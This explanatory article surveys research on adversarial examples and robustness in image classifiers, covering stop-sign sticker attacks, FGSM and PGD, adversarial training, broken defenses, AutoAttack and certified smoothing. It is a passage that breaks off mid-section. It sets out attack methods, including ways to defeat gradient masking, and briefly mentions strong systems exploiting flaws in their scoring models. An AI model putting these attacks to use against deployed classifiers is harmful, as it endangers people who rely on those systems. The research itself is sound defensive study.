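# What happened to image-classifier robustness and distribution-shift research after AI safety turned to language models

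## What vision robustness research studied and why it counted as AI safety

Vision robustness research studies how image-recognition models fail when their inputs change, and how to prevent those failures. From about 2016 to 2022 it made up much of the academic work on AI safety. Researchers showed that changes to a photograph too small for a person to notice could make an accurate model give absurd answers. They also proved limits on the damage such changes could do, tested models on rainy and blurred pictures, and looked for ways to detect pictures unlike any in the training data. After 2022 most safety researchers turned to language models, the systems behind chatbots. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, describe the same move among researchers who study attacks on models and defenses against them. Whether the older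 work died out, carried on or changed its subject depends on the part.

### A sticker on a stop sign

An image classifier takes an image, as a grid of pixel values, and returns one label from a fixed list. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) writes this as C(x) = y, where y is one of L labels. L is 43 for a classifier that uses the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection of about 40,000 road-sign images. Developers train the classifier on most of the images and hold back the rest as a test set. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. For *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues trained two road-sign classifiers. One had a clean accuracy of 91%, and the other, trained on the German signs, had 95.7%.

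Researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. One classifier labelled it "Speed Limit 45" in every photograph from the laboratory test and in 84.8% of the video frames shot from a moving car. The stickers also worked against a second classifier, in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the frames. The researchers designed the stickers using a computer search for a single pattern that would push the classifier toward the wrong label across many views of the sign, at different distances, angles and light levels. The search confined the change to a patch of the sign's surface so that it would pass for graffiti, and penalized colors that a printer cannot reproduce.

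The search is feasible because it can use gradients, which are also used to train networks. In training, the gradient gives the direction in which to nudge each of the network's weights to reduce its error. As the 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains, the same calculation applied to the pixels gives the direction in which to nudge the image to increase the error.

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed, usually slightly, to make a model get it wrong. Stickers are a relatively large change of this kind. Most studies altered digital images, changing many pixels by a very small amount each.

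How bad a failure is depends on what the attacker had to do to cause it, so researchers define a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defenses, divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a specific one, such as "Speed Limit 45" (a targeted attack). The guide recommends assuming that the attacker knows the full design of the defense, a rule taken from cryptography, and testing with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defense.

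The attacker's capability is usually expressed as one number, the perturbation budget ε (epsilon). An altered image x′ counts only if its distance from the original x is at most ε. An l-infinity bound of 8/255 lets each pixel value change by at most 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. An l2 bound of 0.5 limits the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the summed squares, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1), so the attacker can concentrate the change in one corner or spread it thinly across the image. Results under different threat models are not comparable, a point that the survey *Physical AI* was still making about attacks on robots in 2026.

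Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a specified attack. The attack must be specified because nobody can check every permitted change to an image, and an attack can miss changes that would cause an error. Measured robust accuracy can therefore overestimate robustness, which is why the field later adopted AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, as its standard test. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a proof shows that the answer stays correct for every change within the budget. It can underestimate robustness. One way to get such a proof is randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the image. Suppose that a sign classifier gets 957 of 1,000 test signs right, that 600 survive the best known attack at some budget, and that 400 come with a proof at that budget. The number that no permitted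 change can break then lies between 400 and 600.

In March 2023, the safety nonprofit FAR.AI collected real examples of such gaps on ImageNet, the standard large dataset of photographs, in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. DiffPure, a leading defense without proofs, had 74% clean accuracy and 43% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255. DensePure, a leading certified method, had 84% clean accuracy and 77.8% certified accuracy at a small l2 budget, which fell to 54.6% when the budget tripled. The best undefended classifier of the time reached 91.0% on clean images.

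### Fog, and a sign outside the list

An image classifier can also fail without an attacker. Fog can make a stop sign look grey and blurred, and if the training set held few pictures like that, the classifier faces distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) set two goals for this situation: the model should often perform well on the new data, and there should be some signal when it does not. The paper warned of confident errors that go unnoticed, such as a wrong diagnosis with so high a confidence score that no doctor reviews it.

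One classical remedy assumes that only the inputs change and that the right answer for each input stays the same. Fog fits this assumption fairly well, since a stop sign in fog is still a stop sign. A developer can then weight each training image x by p*(x)/p₀(x), where p₀ is the training distribution and p* is the distribution the system will face in use, so that foggy images count for more. Amodei and colleagues point out that the weights become very unstable unless the two distributions are close, and that nobody can test the assumption from the inputs alone. Much of the later work was more empirical. Researchers photographed or simulated bad conditions and counted errors, and sometimes measured effective robustness, meaning accuracy on shifted data beyond what ordinary test accuracy predicts. The CURE-TSR dataset of traffic signs, which *Distorted Representation Space Characterization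 Through Backpropagated Gradients* (2019) used, has 12 conditions such as rain, lens blur and a dirty lens, each at five levels. Changes other than weather can also reduce performance. Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, found that leading sign-recognition systems lost 20 to 30 points on a standard detection score just from switching from still images to the video they were taken from.

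A traffic-sign classifier with 43 labels returns one of them for any image, so it will always mislabel a kind of sign that was missing from its training data. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier shown a fish. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection flags inputs unlike the training data so that the model can abstain. *Metric Learning for Novelty and Anomaly Detection* (2018) tested it on traffic-sign classes left out of training and on image patches with no sign in them. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (2025), separate networks predict a sign's class, shape and color, and the system flags combinations that break known rules, such as a "stop" sign predicted to be triangular and blue. The simplest version of this check ranked an unfamiliar input as stranger than a familiar one in over 86% of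 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

So there are three questions, and a good answer to one may be useless for the others:

- Can an attacker find a permitted change that makes the answer wrong?
- Does accuracy hold up when conditions change with nobody trying to cause harm?
- Does the system notice when the input has no right answer on its list?

The literature does not separate these categories so neatly. *Distorted Representation Space Characterization* counts rainy and blurred signs as out-of-distribution (OOD), although "stop" remains the correct label for them. A clearer way to sort cases is by what the system should do. It should still classify a sign in fog, but decline to classify a kind of sign it was never taught. Some cases remain borderline. In an example from the Future of Life Institute's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a cat classifier has seen only house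 cats and dogs, and nothing in its data settles whether a wild cat is a cat. Attackers can also create OOD inputs deliberately. *An Algorithm for Out-Of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder* (2020) attacked a sign classifier with over 99% accuracy, producing images of pure noise whose internal representation was almost identical to that of a stop sign. Any OOD detector that relied on that representation would have let them through.

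### Why safety researchers cared

The central worry in AI safety is that a very capable system might do something its makers never intended. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) linked problems as ordinary as misread road signs to that worry. It called adversarial examples "a concrete problem in AI safety" that researchers could address in the short term, on the grounds that even simple algorithms already behaved in ways their designers had not intended.

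Image classifiers were also convenient to study, because they were about the strongest learned systems that a university group could train, retrain and take apart. Carlini and colleagues observed that classifiers had come close to human accuracy on ordinary images, but an attacker could often reduce them to random guessing. Researchers knew the architecture and training data, and could rerun an experiment with one thing changed. Rando and colleagues contrast this with language models, where a single training run can cost millions of dollars and the developer may alter the model without notice.

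The failures also looked like small versions of the ones people feared in advanced systems. The post *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which came out of research at OpenAI, describes a particularly worrying case, in which an advanced system performs well throughout training but still behaves unacceptably on some input. A stop sign that a classifier misreads because of stickers is a harmless example. Random testing is a poor way to find such inputs. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure. A determined attacker's failure to find such an input is much better evidence that the system is reliable.

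FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* later described a more direct link to AI safety. Many plans for controlling a strong system train it against a second model that scores its behavior. If the scoring model has adversarial examples, training rewards the strong system for finding them. This made image results relevant to a dispute about AI in general. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes a 2018 exchange in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, expected "weird squiggles" in anything learned by gradient descent and said more computing power would not remove them. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that adversarial training (training on attacked inputs generated along the way) would probably work with enough model capacity and data. The essay tentatively favors Christiano's view, citing experiments in which small changes to images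 that altered a hardened classifier's answers also altered people's.

Research agendas of the period therefore included all three questions. Amodei and colleagues made distributional shift one of their five problems. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) put attackers and rare events under "Robustness" and anomaly detection under "Monitoring", two categories it listed alongside "Alignment". Its own road-sign examples were stop signs that a car should ignore: one that a traffic officer holds upside down, one on a shirt, and one on the side of a bus.

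### Do tiny changes matter?

Some robustness researchers doubted the field's usual rules. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) reviewed well over fifty defense papers and found that all of them used nearly the same setup, in which the attacker receives a random test image and may change it only within a small ε. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would be limited to undetectable changes and found no compelling case. For example, someone streaming a pay-per-view boxing match without permission can crop the picture as much as viewers will tolerate, and someone who wants cars to run a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down.

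They also had technical objections. Distance in pixel values is a poor measure of how different two images look to people. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but it is usually a large change by any of these measures. An attacker can also submit unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong, and defenses that reduce accuracy on clean images make that easier. The researchers tested the strongest defense then known for handwritten digits on images where only the background had been altered and the digit was still readable. Accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused errors, after a median of six tries.

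Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, partly disagreed. He argued that security depends more on how easily attackers can find and repeat an error than on how many errors exist, and that developers should decide how much clean accuracy to trade for robust accuracy based on how often they expect attacks. In one comparison in the paper, a hardened model was worth its loss of clean accuracy only if attacks occurred at least 7.1% of the time.

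The usual reply is that robustness to small changes is necessary but not sufficient for broader robustness. Carlini and colleagues concede that it does not imply robustness to realistic attacks, but think it "almost certainly the case" that a model without it will fail realistic attacks too. Tiny changes are among the changes that leave an image's content recognizable, so a model that fails on them cannot be robust to all such changes. Limiting the size of the changes also gives researchers a problem they can state exactly and score.

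This holds up well where the attacker controls the file, as with an image uploaded to a moderation filter, but less well on the road. Eykholt and colleagues note that a camera may not register very small changes, so a car could in principle be safe from every physical attack a person could carry out and still fail the digital test. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) reports that the stickers Eykholt and colleagues used had not fooled the leading detectors, which locate signs in a whole scene rather than label a cropped picture, although Eykholt and colleagues say they later extended the method to one detector, YOLO.

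Even if the small problem must be solved before the large one, progress on it may not carry over, and on this point Gilmer and colleagues had the stronger argument. The best solutions trained directly against the chosen budget and seemed not to generalize to other kinds of change. By 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues, including Carlini, were advising researchers not to concentrate too heavily on any one simplification. In 2025 Rando and colleagues, again including Carlini, still considered the small-change problem largely unsolved, but defended it as defined well enough for researchers to tell whether they were making progress.

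### What would count as decline

"The field moved on" can mean that a line of research shrank, stabilized or was absorbed, and each claim needs different evidence. A line of research shrank if it has fewer papers, people or funds than before; a falling share of a growing literature is not enough. It stabilized if its output is steady and it has its own venues, benchmarks and users. It was absorbed if its methods or people continue under language-model headings. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) is an early example of methods continuing this way. It applied adversarial training to text, with human adversaries searching for passages that would get past a filter meant to stop a text generator from describing injuries. Carlini's path from the 2019 guide to the 2025 paper on language models is an example of a person continuing this way.

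A line of research can meet more than one of these tests. If its best-known researchers leave to work on language models while engineers who need the results for cars or aircraft keep the benchmarks running, it has both stabilized and been absorbed. If nobody replaces the researchers who left, it has both shrunk and been absorbed.

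## 2013 to 2020: attacks, broken defenses and adversarial training

By the end of 2020, research on adversarial examples had a standard defense, adversarial training, and a standard test, AutoAttack. Both came out of seven years in which a small group of researchers repeatedly broke the defenses that others proposed.

### Why small changes add up

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and described a way to find them. For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that made the network label x + r as l. The exact minimum is too hard to compute, so they used a standard optimizer to minimize c·|r| + loss(x + r, l) for various values of c. The loss is low when the network assigns the label l, so c sets how much keeping the change small matters relative to getting that label. The search succeeded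 on every image they tried.

On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, changes designed to fool a network reduced accuracy to 0% at a size of about 0.06 per pixel (on a scale of 0 to 1), while random noise more than ten times as large left it at 51%. Images altered to fool one network also fooled others, which misclassified between 2% and 87% of them, depending on the pair of networks. An attacker who cannot see inside a model can therefore sometimes fool it with changes designed on a substitute.

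*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered an explanation that needs only arithmetic. CIFAR-10, the dataset behind most of the results below, has 60,000 color images in ten classes such as trucks and airplanes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. Suppose a linear classifier computes a score w·x by multiplying each value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adding the results. An attacker who may change each value by up to ε can add ε where the weight is positive and subtract ε where it is negative. These changes all raise the score, by a total of ε times the sum of |wᵢ|.

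With weights of size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the shift is 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. Each value contributes about 0.0003 of that. If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of the changes would cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.017. The possible shift in the score grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same.

For a deep network, the gradient of the loss takes the place of the weights. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel value by ε in whichever direction increases the loss:

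x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one gradient computation, so it was fast enough to use during training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on a mixture of clean and attacked images, and its error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

The linear explanation is incomplete. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced where a network stops being linear along a straight line from an image. An image and its FGSM version usually lay in different linear regions, and the network was less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. Summing tiny changes over thousands of pixels still explains how they can have a large effect. But if the gradient changes along the way, an attacker does better by taking several small steps and recomputing the gradient after each.

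### Training on the worst case

Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this. For an l-infinity budget ε, it works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move each value by a small step α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Clip any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to the limit.
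5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this attack the core of a training method. They wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, y is the correct label and δ is the attacker's change. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. In practice, the developer runs PGD on each batch of images, then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked versions. If the inner maximum were exact and the final loss close to zero, no permitted change could fool the network on the training images.

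PGD finds only a local maximum of the loss, so it could miss a more damaging change to the image. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places, but their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that a network able to resist PGD would resist any attack that relies on gradients alone. They had experimental evidence but no proof, and the conjecture has held up well for networks trained this way.

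Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network had 87.3% clean accuracy, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Training on FGSM images alone failed at this budget because the network learned to recognize only the narrow set of changes that FGSM makes and had no resistance to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class.

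### The cost in accuracy and data

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, tried to control the loss of clean accuracy. They split the robust error into two parts: images that the classifier gets wrong anyway, and images that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each:

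L(f(x), y) + β · max over allowed x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second, weighted by β, penalizes any difference between the answers for the clean and the attacked image. Raising β from 0.1 to 5 on one network lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7% and raised accuracy under PGD from 26.5% to 50.6%.

Zhang and colleagues also gave a toy example in which the most accurate classifier has no robustness. The example divides a line into strips of width ε with alternating labels, so a perturbation of at most ε can move any point into the other class. The measured trade-off is better evidence about images, because researchers choose perturbation budgets for images that are small enough to leave the true label unchanged.

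With a larger network, TRADES reached 56.6% accuracy under twenty-step PGD, compared with 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Most of that gain came from stopping training early. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through adversarial training and then falls, even as it keeps rising on the training images, which they called robust overfitting. With plain adversarial training, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked at 56.8% and ended at 48.6%, and on ImageNet it fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. Stopping at the peak matched TRADES, whose published result had also depended on stopping early. When Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) stopped both methods early in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, TRADES was still ahead, but by about one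 point instead of nearly ten.

Overfitting suggests too little data, and Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues had already given a reason to expect a shortage in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). They studied two classes of points, each scattered in a bell curve around its own center in d dimensions. With a suitable spread, one example is enough to learn a classifier with 1% error. For robustness to l-infinity changes of size ε, the number of examples has to grow roughly as ε²√d, whatever the learning algorithm. In a second model, where every coordinate is either +1 or −1, rounding each coordinate of the input to the nearer value removes the need for extra examples. MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, which helps explain why defenses that looked strong on MNIST often did little on CIFAR-10. A later survey, *It Is All About Data* (2023), also reports that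 the number of extra examples robustness requires depends on the distribution of the data.

The extra images did not need human labels. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) took 500,000 pictures from a large web collection, had an ordinary classifier label them, and added them to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) found that unlabeled images gave over 95% of the improvement from the same number of labeled ones. By 2023 researchers were generating the extra images, and *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) found that robust overfitting nearly disappeared with 20 million of them.

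### Broken defenses

Adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training, according to Zhang and colleagues, and it reduces accuracy on clean images. Researchers therefore proposed many alternatives, but most failed against determined attacks.

Some researchers tried to detect adversarial examples and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods from the first seven papers on the subject and got past all of them. Against an attacker who knew the method, five added no robustness, three added a little and two helped only on simple datasets. One method trained the classifier with an extra class for adversarial images, and it caught 98.5% of attacks when the attacker didn't know about it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the new classifier directly, they succeeded every time, with changes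 only 10% larger on average than before. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) broke several combinations of methods and found them little better than their individual parts.

Other defenses appeared to stop PGD itself, usually through gradient masking, in which a defense hides the gradient that an attack follows but doesn't remove the adversarial examples. For example, a defense might round each pixel to one of a few brightness levels before classifying the image. A very small change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The measured robust accuracy is then high only because PGD failed to find adversarial examples that still exist.

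In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that had no proofs but were claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and the method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

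The attacks were fairly simple. If a defense rounded or cleaned up the image, the attacker ran the image through the full defense but computed the gradient as if the clean-up step did nothing. If a defense added randomness, the attacker averaged the gradient over many random draws. Other defenses ran a long optimization on each image before classifying it, which made gradients vanish or explode. The attacker got around this by rewriting the problem in variables that avoided the optimization.

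Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of masking:

- One-step attacks beat many-step attacks.
- Attacks that cannot see inside the model beat attacks that can.
- An unlimited budget does not bring accuracy to zero.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not help the attacker.

Some later papers treated the absence of these signs as proof of real robustness. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that some defenses that mask their gradients still pass all five checks.

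Testing practice did improve. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues reported that almost no defense papers used adaptive attacks in 2017, a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Using existing techniques, they still broke all thirteen of the recent defenses they took from leading conferences, most of which had gone through adaptive tests. The original researchers had often reused an attack designed for an earlier defense without adapting it to their own.

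These counts are not failure rates for all defenses. Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defenses to illustrate different ideas, though they did not select them by result. The two earlier studies came closer to covering every defense of the kind they examined. Carlini co-wrote all three studies, which suggests that few people were doing this work. A research group with a new defense could not count on anyone having the time to attack it properly.

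### AutoAttack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that partly automates the testing of defenses. An image counts as robust only if the classifier still labels it correctly under all four attacks.

The first attack is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with large steps and halves them when the loss stops rising often enough, restarting from the best point so far. The second uses the same procedure with a different loss. The usual loss gives almost no gradient when a network is extremely confident, so a developer can seem to gain robustness just by scaling up the network's scores. The new loss divides the difference between the scores of the correct class and a rival by another difference between scores, which cancels the scale. On one CIFAR-10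 model, the first attack left 79.7% accuracy and the second left 41.2%. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients, so masking gradients does not stop it.

Croce and Hein re-tested 49 published models that involve no randomness. AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of them, and the exception differed by 0.03 points. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. Some of the CIFAR-10 results, at budgets of 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031, were:

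| Defense | Clean accuracy | Reported robust accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with 500,000 unlabeled images | 89.7% | 62.5% | 59.5% |
| Plain adversarial training, stopped early | 85.3% | 58.0% | 53.4% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 56.4% | 53.1% |
| Plain adversarial training, 2017 | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| The defense with the highest reported figure | 90.3% | 68.7% | 36.5% |
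| k-winners-take-all | 79.3% | 52.4% | 18.5% |

The first four lost a few points each and kept their order. The apparent leader, k-winners-take-all, fell below the 2017 baseline. It keeps only the largest signals in each layer so that gradients become useless, and it was also among the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke. Square Attack alone reduced its accuracy to 20.4%, well below its accuracy under either version of PGD, which is one of the warning signs from 2018.

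Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, as a minimum test for any new defense. A low score is conclusive evidence that a defense is weak, because the test produces actual adversarial examples, but a defense with a high score may still fail against other attacks. AutoAttack is therefore consistent with the claim by Tramèr and colleagues that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

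### RobustBench

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) described a public leaderboard of the same name, designed around that limitation. They counted more than 3,000 existing papers on adversarial examples, and it was often unclear which defenses worked. An earlier site, RobustML, had collected defenses and relied on volunteers to attack them, but too few did.

RobustBench ranks models against an attacker who knows everything about the model and whose changes to an image are capped at a fixed size. The cap is 8/255 (l-infinity) or 0.5 (l2) on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and 4/255 (l-infinity) on ImageNet. Separate rankings cover ordinary corruptions such as blur. The organizers run AutoAttack themselves instead of accepting submitted scores, and they mark entries that used extra training data.

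They exclude three kinds of defense:

- classifiers whose gradients are zero almost everywhere
- classifiers that give random answers
- classifiers that run an optimization loop on each input

These exclusions correspond closely to the three kinds of masking that Athalye and colleagues found. The organizers accepted that the rules could bias the leaderboard and promised to relax them if someone found a reliable standard test for the excluded defenses. The second rule, for instance, excludes randomized smoothing, even though randomness can provide real as well as apparent robustness.

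If every new defense faces the same four attacks, developers may tune their models to those four, knowingly or not. AutoAttack therefore flags its own results when they look unreliable, and the organizers run further attacks on flagged entries. Anyone may also submit stronger attacks, including adaptive ones, on any listed model. A separate column shows the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has achieved on each model. *VanillaBench* (2026) still described RobustBench as the most widely used benchmark of its kind.

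The best CIFAR-10 result of 2020 came from Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 150 models to see how far adversarial training could go. They combined larger networks, a smoother activation function, averaging of the weights during training, and extra unlabeled images. Weak tests could still overstate robustness. A model trained with one variant of adversarial training scored 71.1% against twenty-step PGD but 60.6% against stronger attacks. Their best network had 91.1% clean accuracy and 65.9% robust accuracy at 8/255, up from a previous best of 59.5%. Without the extra images, robust accuracy was 57.2%. The 65.9% was about 22 points above the 2017 model's score on nearly the same test, but the network still misclassified about one image in three under attack, and Gowal and colleagues thought that further progress might need fundamentally new techniques. The next model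 to top the leaderboard, in March 2021, reached 66.6%.

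## 2018 to 2021: mathematical guarantees for image classifiers

Mathematical proofs of robustness became attractive after attacks broke a series of defenses. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) describes how quickly confident claims about robustness had been disproved. Distillation, which trains a network on another network's outputs, had seemed to stop attacks until Carlini and Wagner broke it. Other researchers had argued that rotation and scaling would make adversarial examples harmless in real scenes, but an attack published the same year disproved this.

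PGD, the strongest standard attack, could miss adversarial examples that existed. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) ran 200 steps of PGD from ten starting points on an image of an eight, and a small digit classifier still labeled it "eight". An exhaustive search within the same perturbation limit found a change that switched the label to "two".

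Several groups therefore looked for certificates, which are proofs that a classifier is robust on a particular image. The two main methods were randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over the classifier's predictions on many noisy copies of the image, and bound propagation, which calculates bounds on the network's outputs across all permitted versions of the image.

### Voting over noisy copies

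Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, borrowed smoothing from differential privacy, a technique for protecting people's records. Differential privacy adds noise to a calculation on a database so that changing one record barely changes the odds of any result. Lecuyer and colleagues treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. If a small change to the pixels can shift each label's average score only slightly, it cannot change which label scores highest when that label has a clear lead. Their defense produced the first certified classifier for ImageNet, which had 60% certified accuracy at an l2 budget of 0.1 and lost 8.5 points of clean accuracy.

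Their proof understated how robust the classifier was. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the exact guarantee. They start from any ordinary classifier f, called the base classifier, and build a smoothed classifier g from it:

g(x) = the label c for which P(f(x + noise) = c) is highest

The noise is Gaussian: every pixel value gets its own random draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose that f gives label A to noisy copies of x with probability pA, and that the runner-up label has probability pB. Then g returns A for every image within an l2 distance R of x, where

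R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. 99% of a bell curve lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above its mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. If pA is at least 0.99, the runner-up's probability is at most 0.01, and the formula simplifies to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(0.99). With σ = 0.5, R is 1.16. An attacker limited to a change of that size could turn one color value from fully dark to fully bright, or change 1,000 values by about 9 each on the scale of 0 to 255.

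The proof works by finding the worst possible base classifier. An attacker who moves the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. The proof assumes only that f labels 99% of the copies A before the move, so the other 1% could lie wherever they do the most harm. Moving the cloud increases its density by the largest factor at the points farthest in the direction of δ. The worst f therefore labels everything on the near side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ as A, and gives everything beyond it another label.

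If A wins 99% of the votes, that boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the image, a distance of 1.16. Moving the image by 1.0 brings the center of the cloud within 0.16 of the boundary, and A still gets 63% of the votes. After a move of 1.16, the center is on the boundary and the vote is tied. Since this worst-case f is a possible classifier, nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

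The theorem was attractive mainly because it holds for networks of any size or design. But the certificate applies to g, so a developer has to deploy the voting procedure along with the network.

### What 100,000 votes can prove

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common label as A.
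2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for A.
3. Calculate a lower bound on pA that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If the bound is above 0.5, return A and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

About 99,100 votes for A give the lower bound of 0.99 in the example above. The guarantee is therefore statistical and has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong for each image.

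Sampling also limits the radius. All 100,000 copies could get the label A by luck even if pA is slightly below 1, so a unanimous vote gives a lower bound on pA of 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. That corresponds to 3.8 standard deviations, so no image can get a radius above about 3.8σ, even if f returns A everywhere. Ten times as many samples would raise the limit only to about 4.35σ.

Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on a graphics card. A prediction without a certificate needed only 100 noisy copies of the image and 0.15 seconds, but the classifier then abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can also cause abstentions by narrowing the vote across the copies, without changing which class wins. The amount of computation has remained a complaint. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) still put it at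 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network per image.

The base classifier also has to recognize very noisy images. At σ = 0.5, the noise in a full-size ImageNet image has a length of about 194, compared with a certified radius of 1.16. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their networks on noisy images. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image, and clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) eased this trade-off by choosing σ separately for each image.

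With the best σ for each budget, certified accuracy on ImageNet was 49% at an l2 budget of 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. The test used 500 sampled images, so each figure could be off by a few points. Random guessing would score 0.1%, and no other certified method had worked on full-size ImageNet images.

### Why smoothing struggles with per-pixel budgets

Most attacks and leaderboards used l-infinity budgets, which limit the change to each pixel value. Changing all d values by ε makes a change of Euclidean (l2) length ε√d, so a guarantee with l2 radius R covers all changes of up to only R/√d per value.

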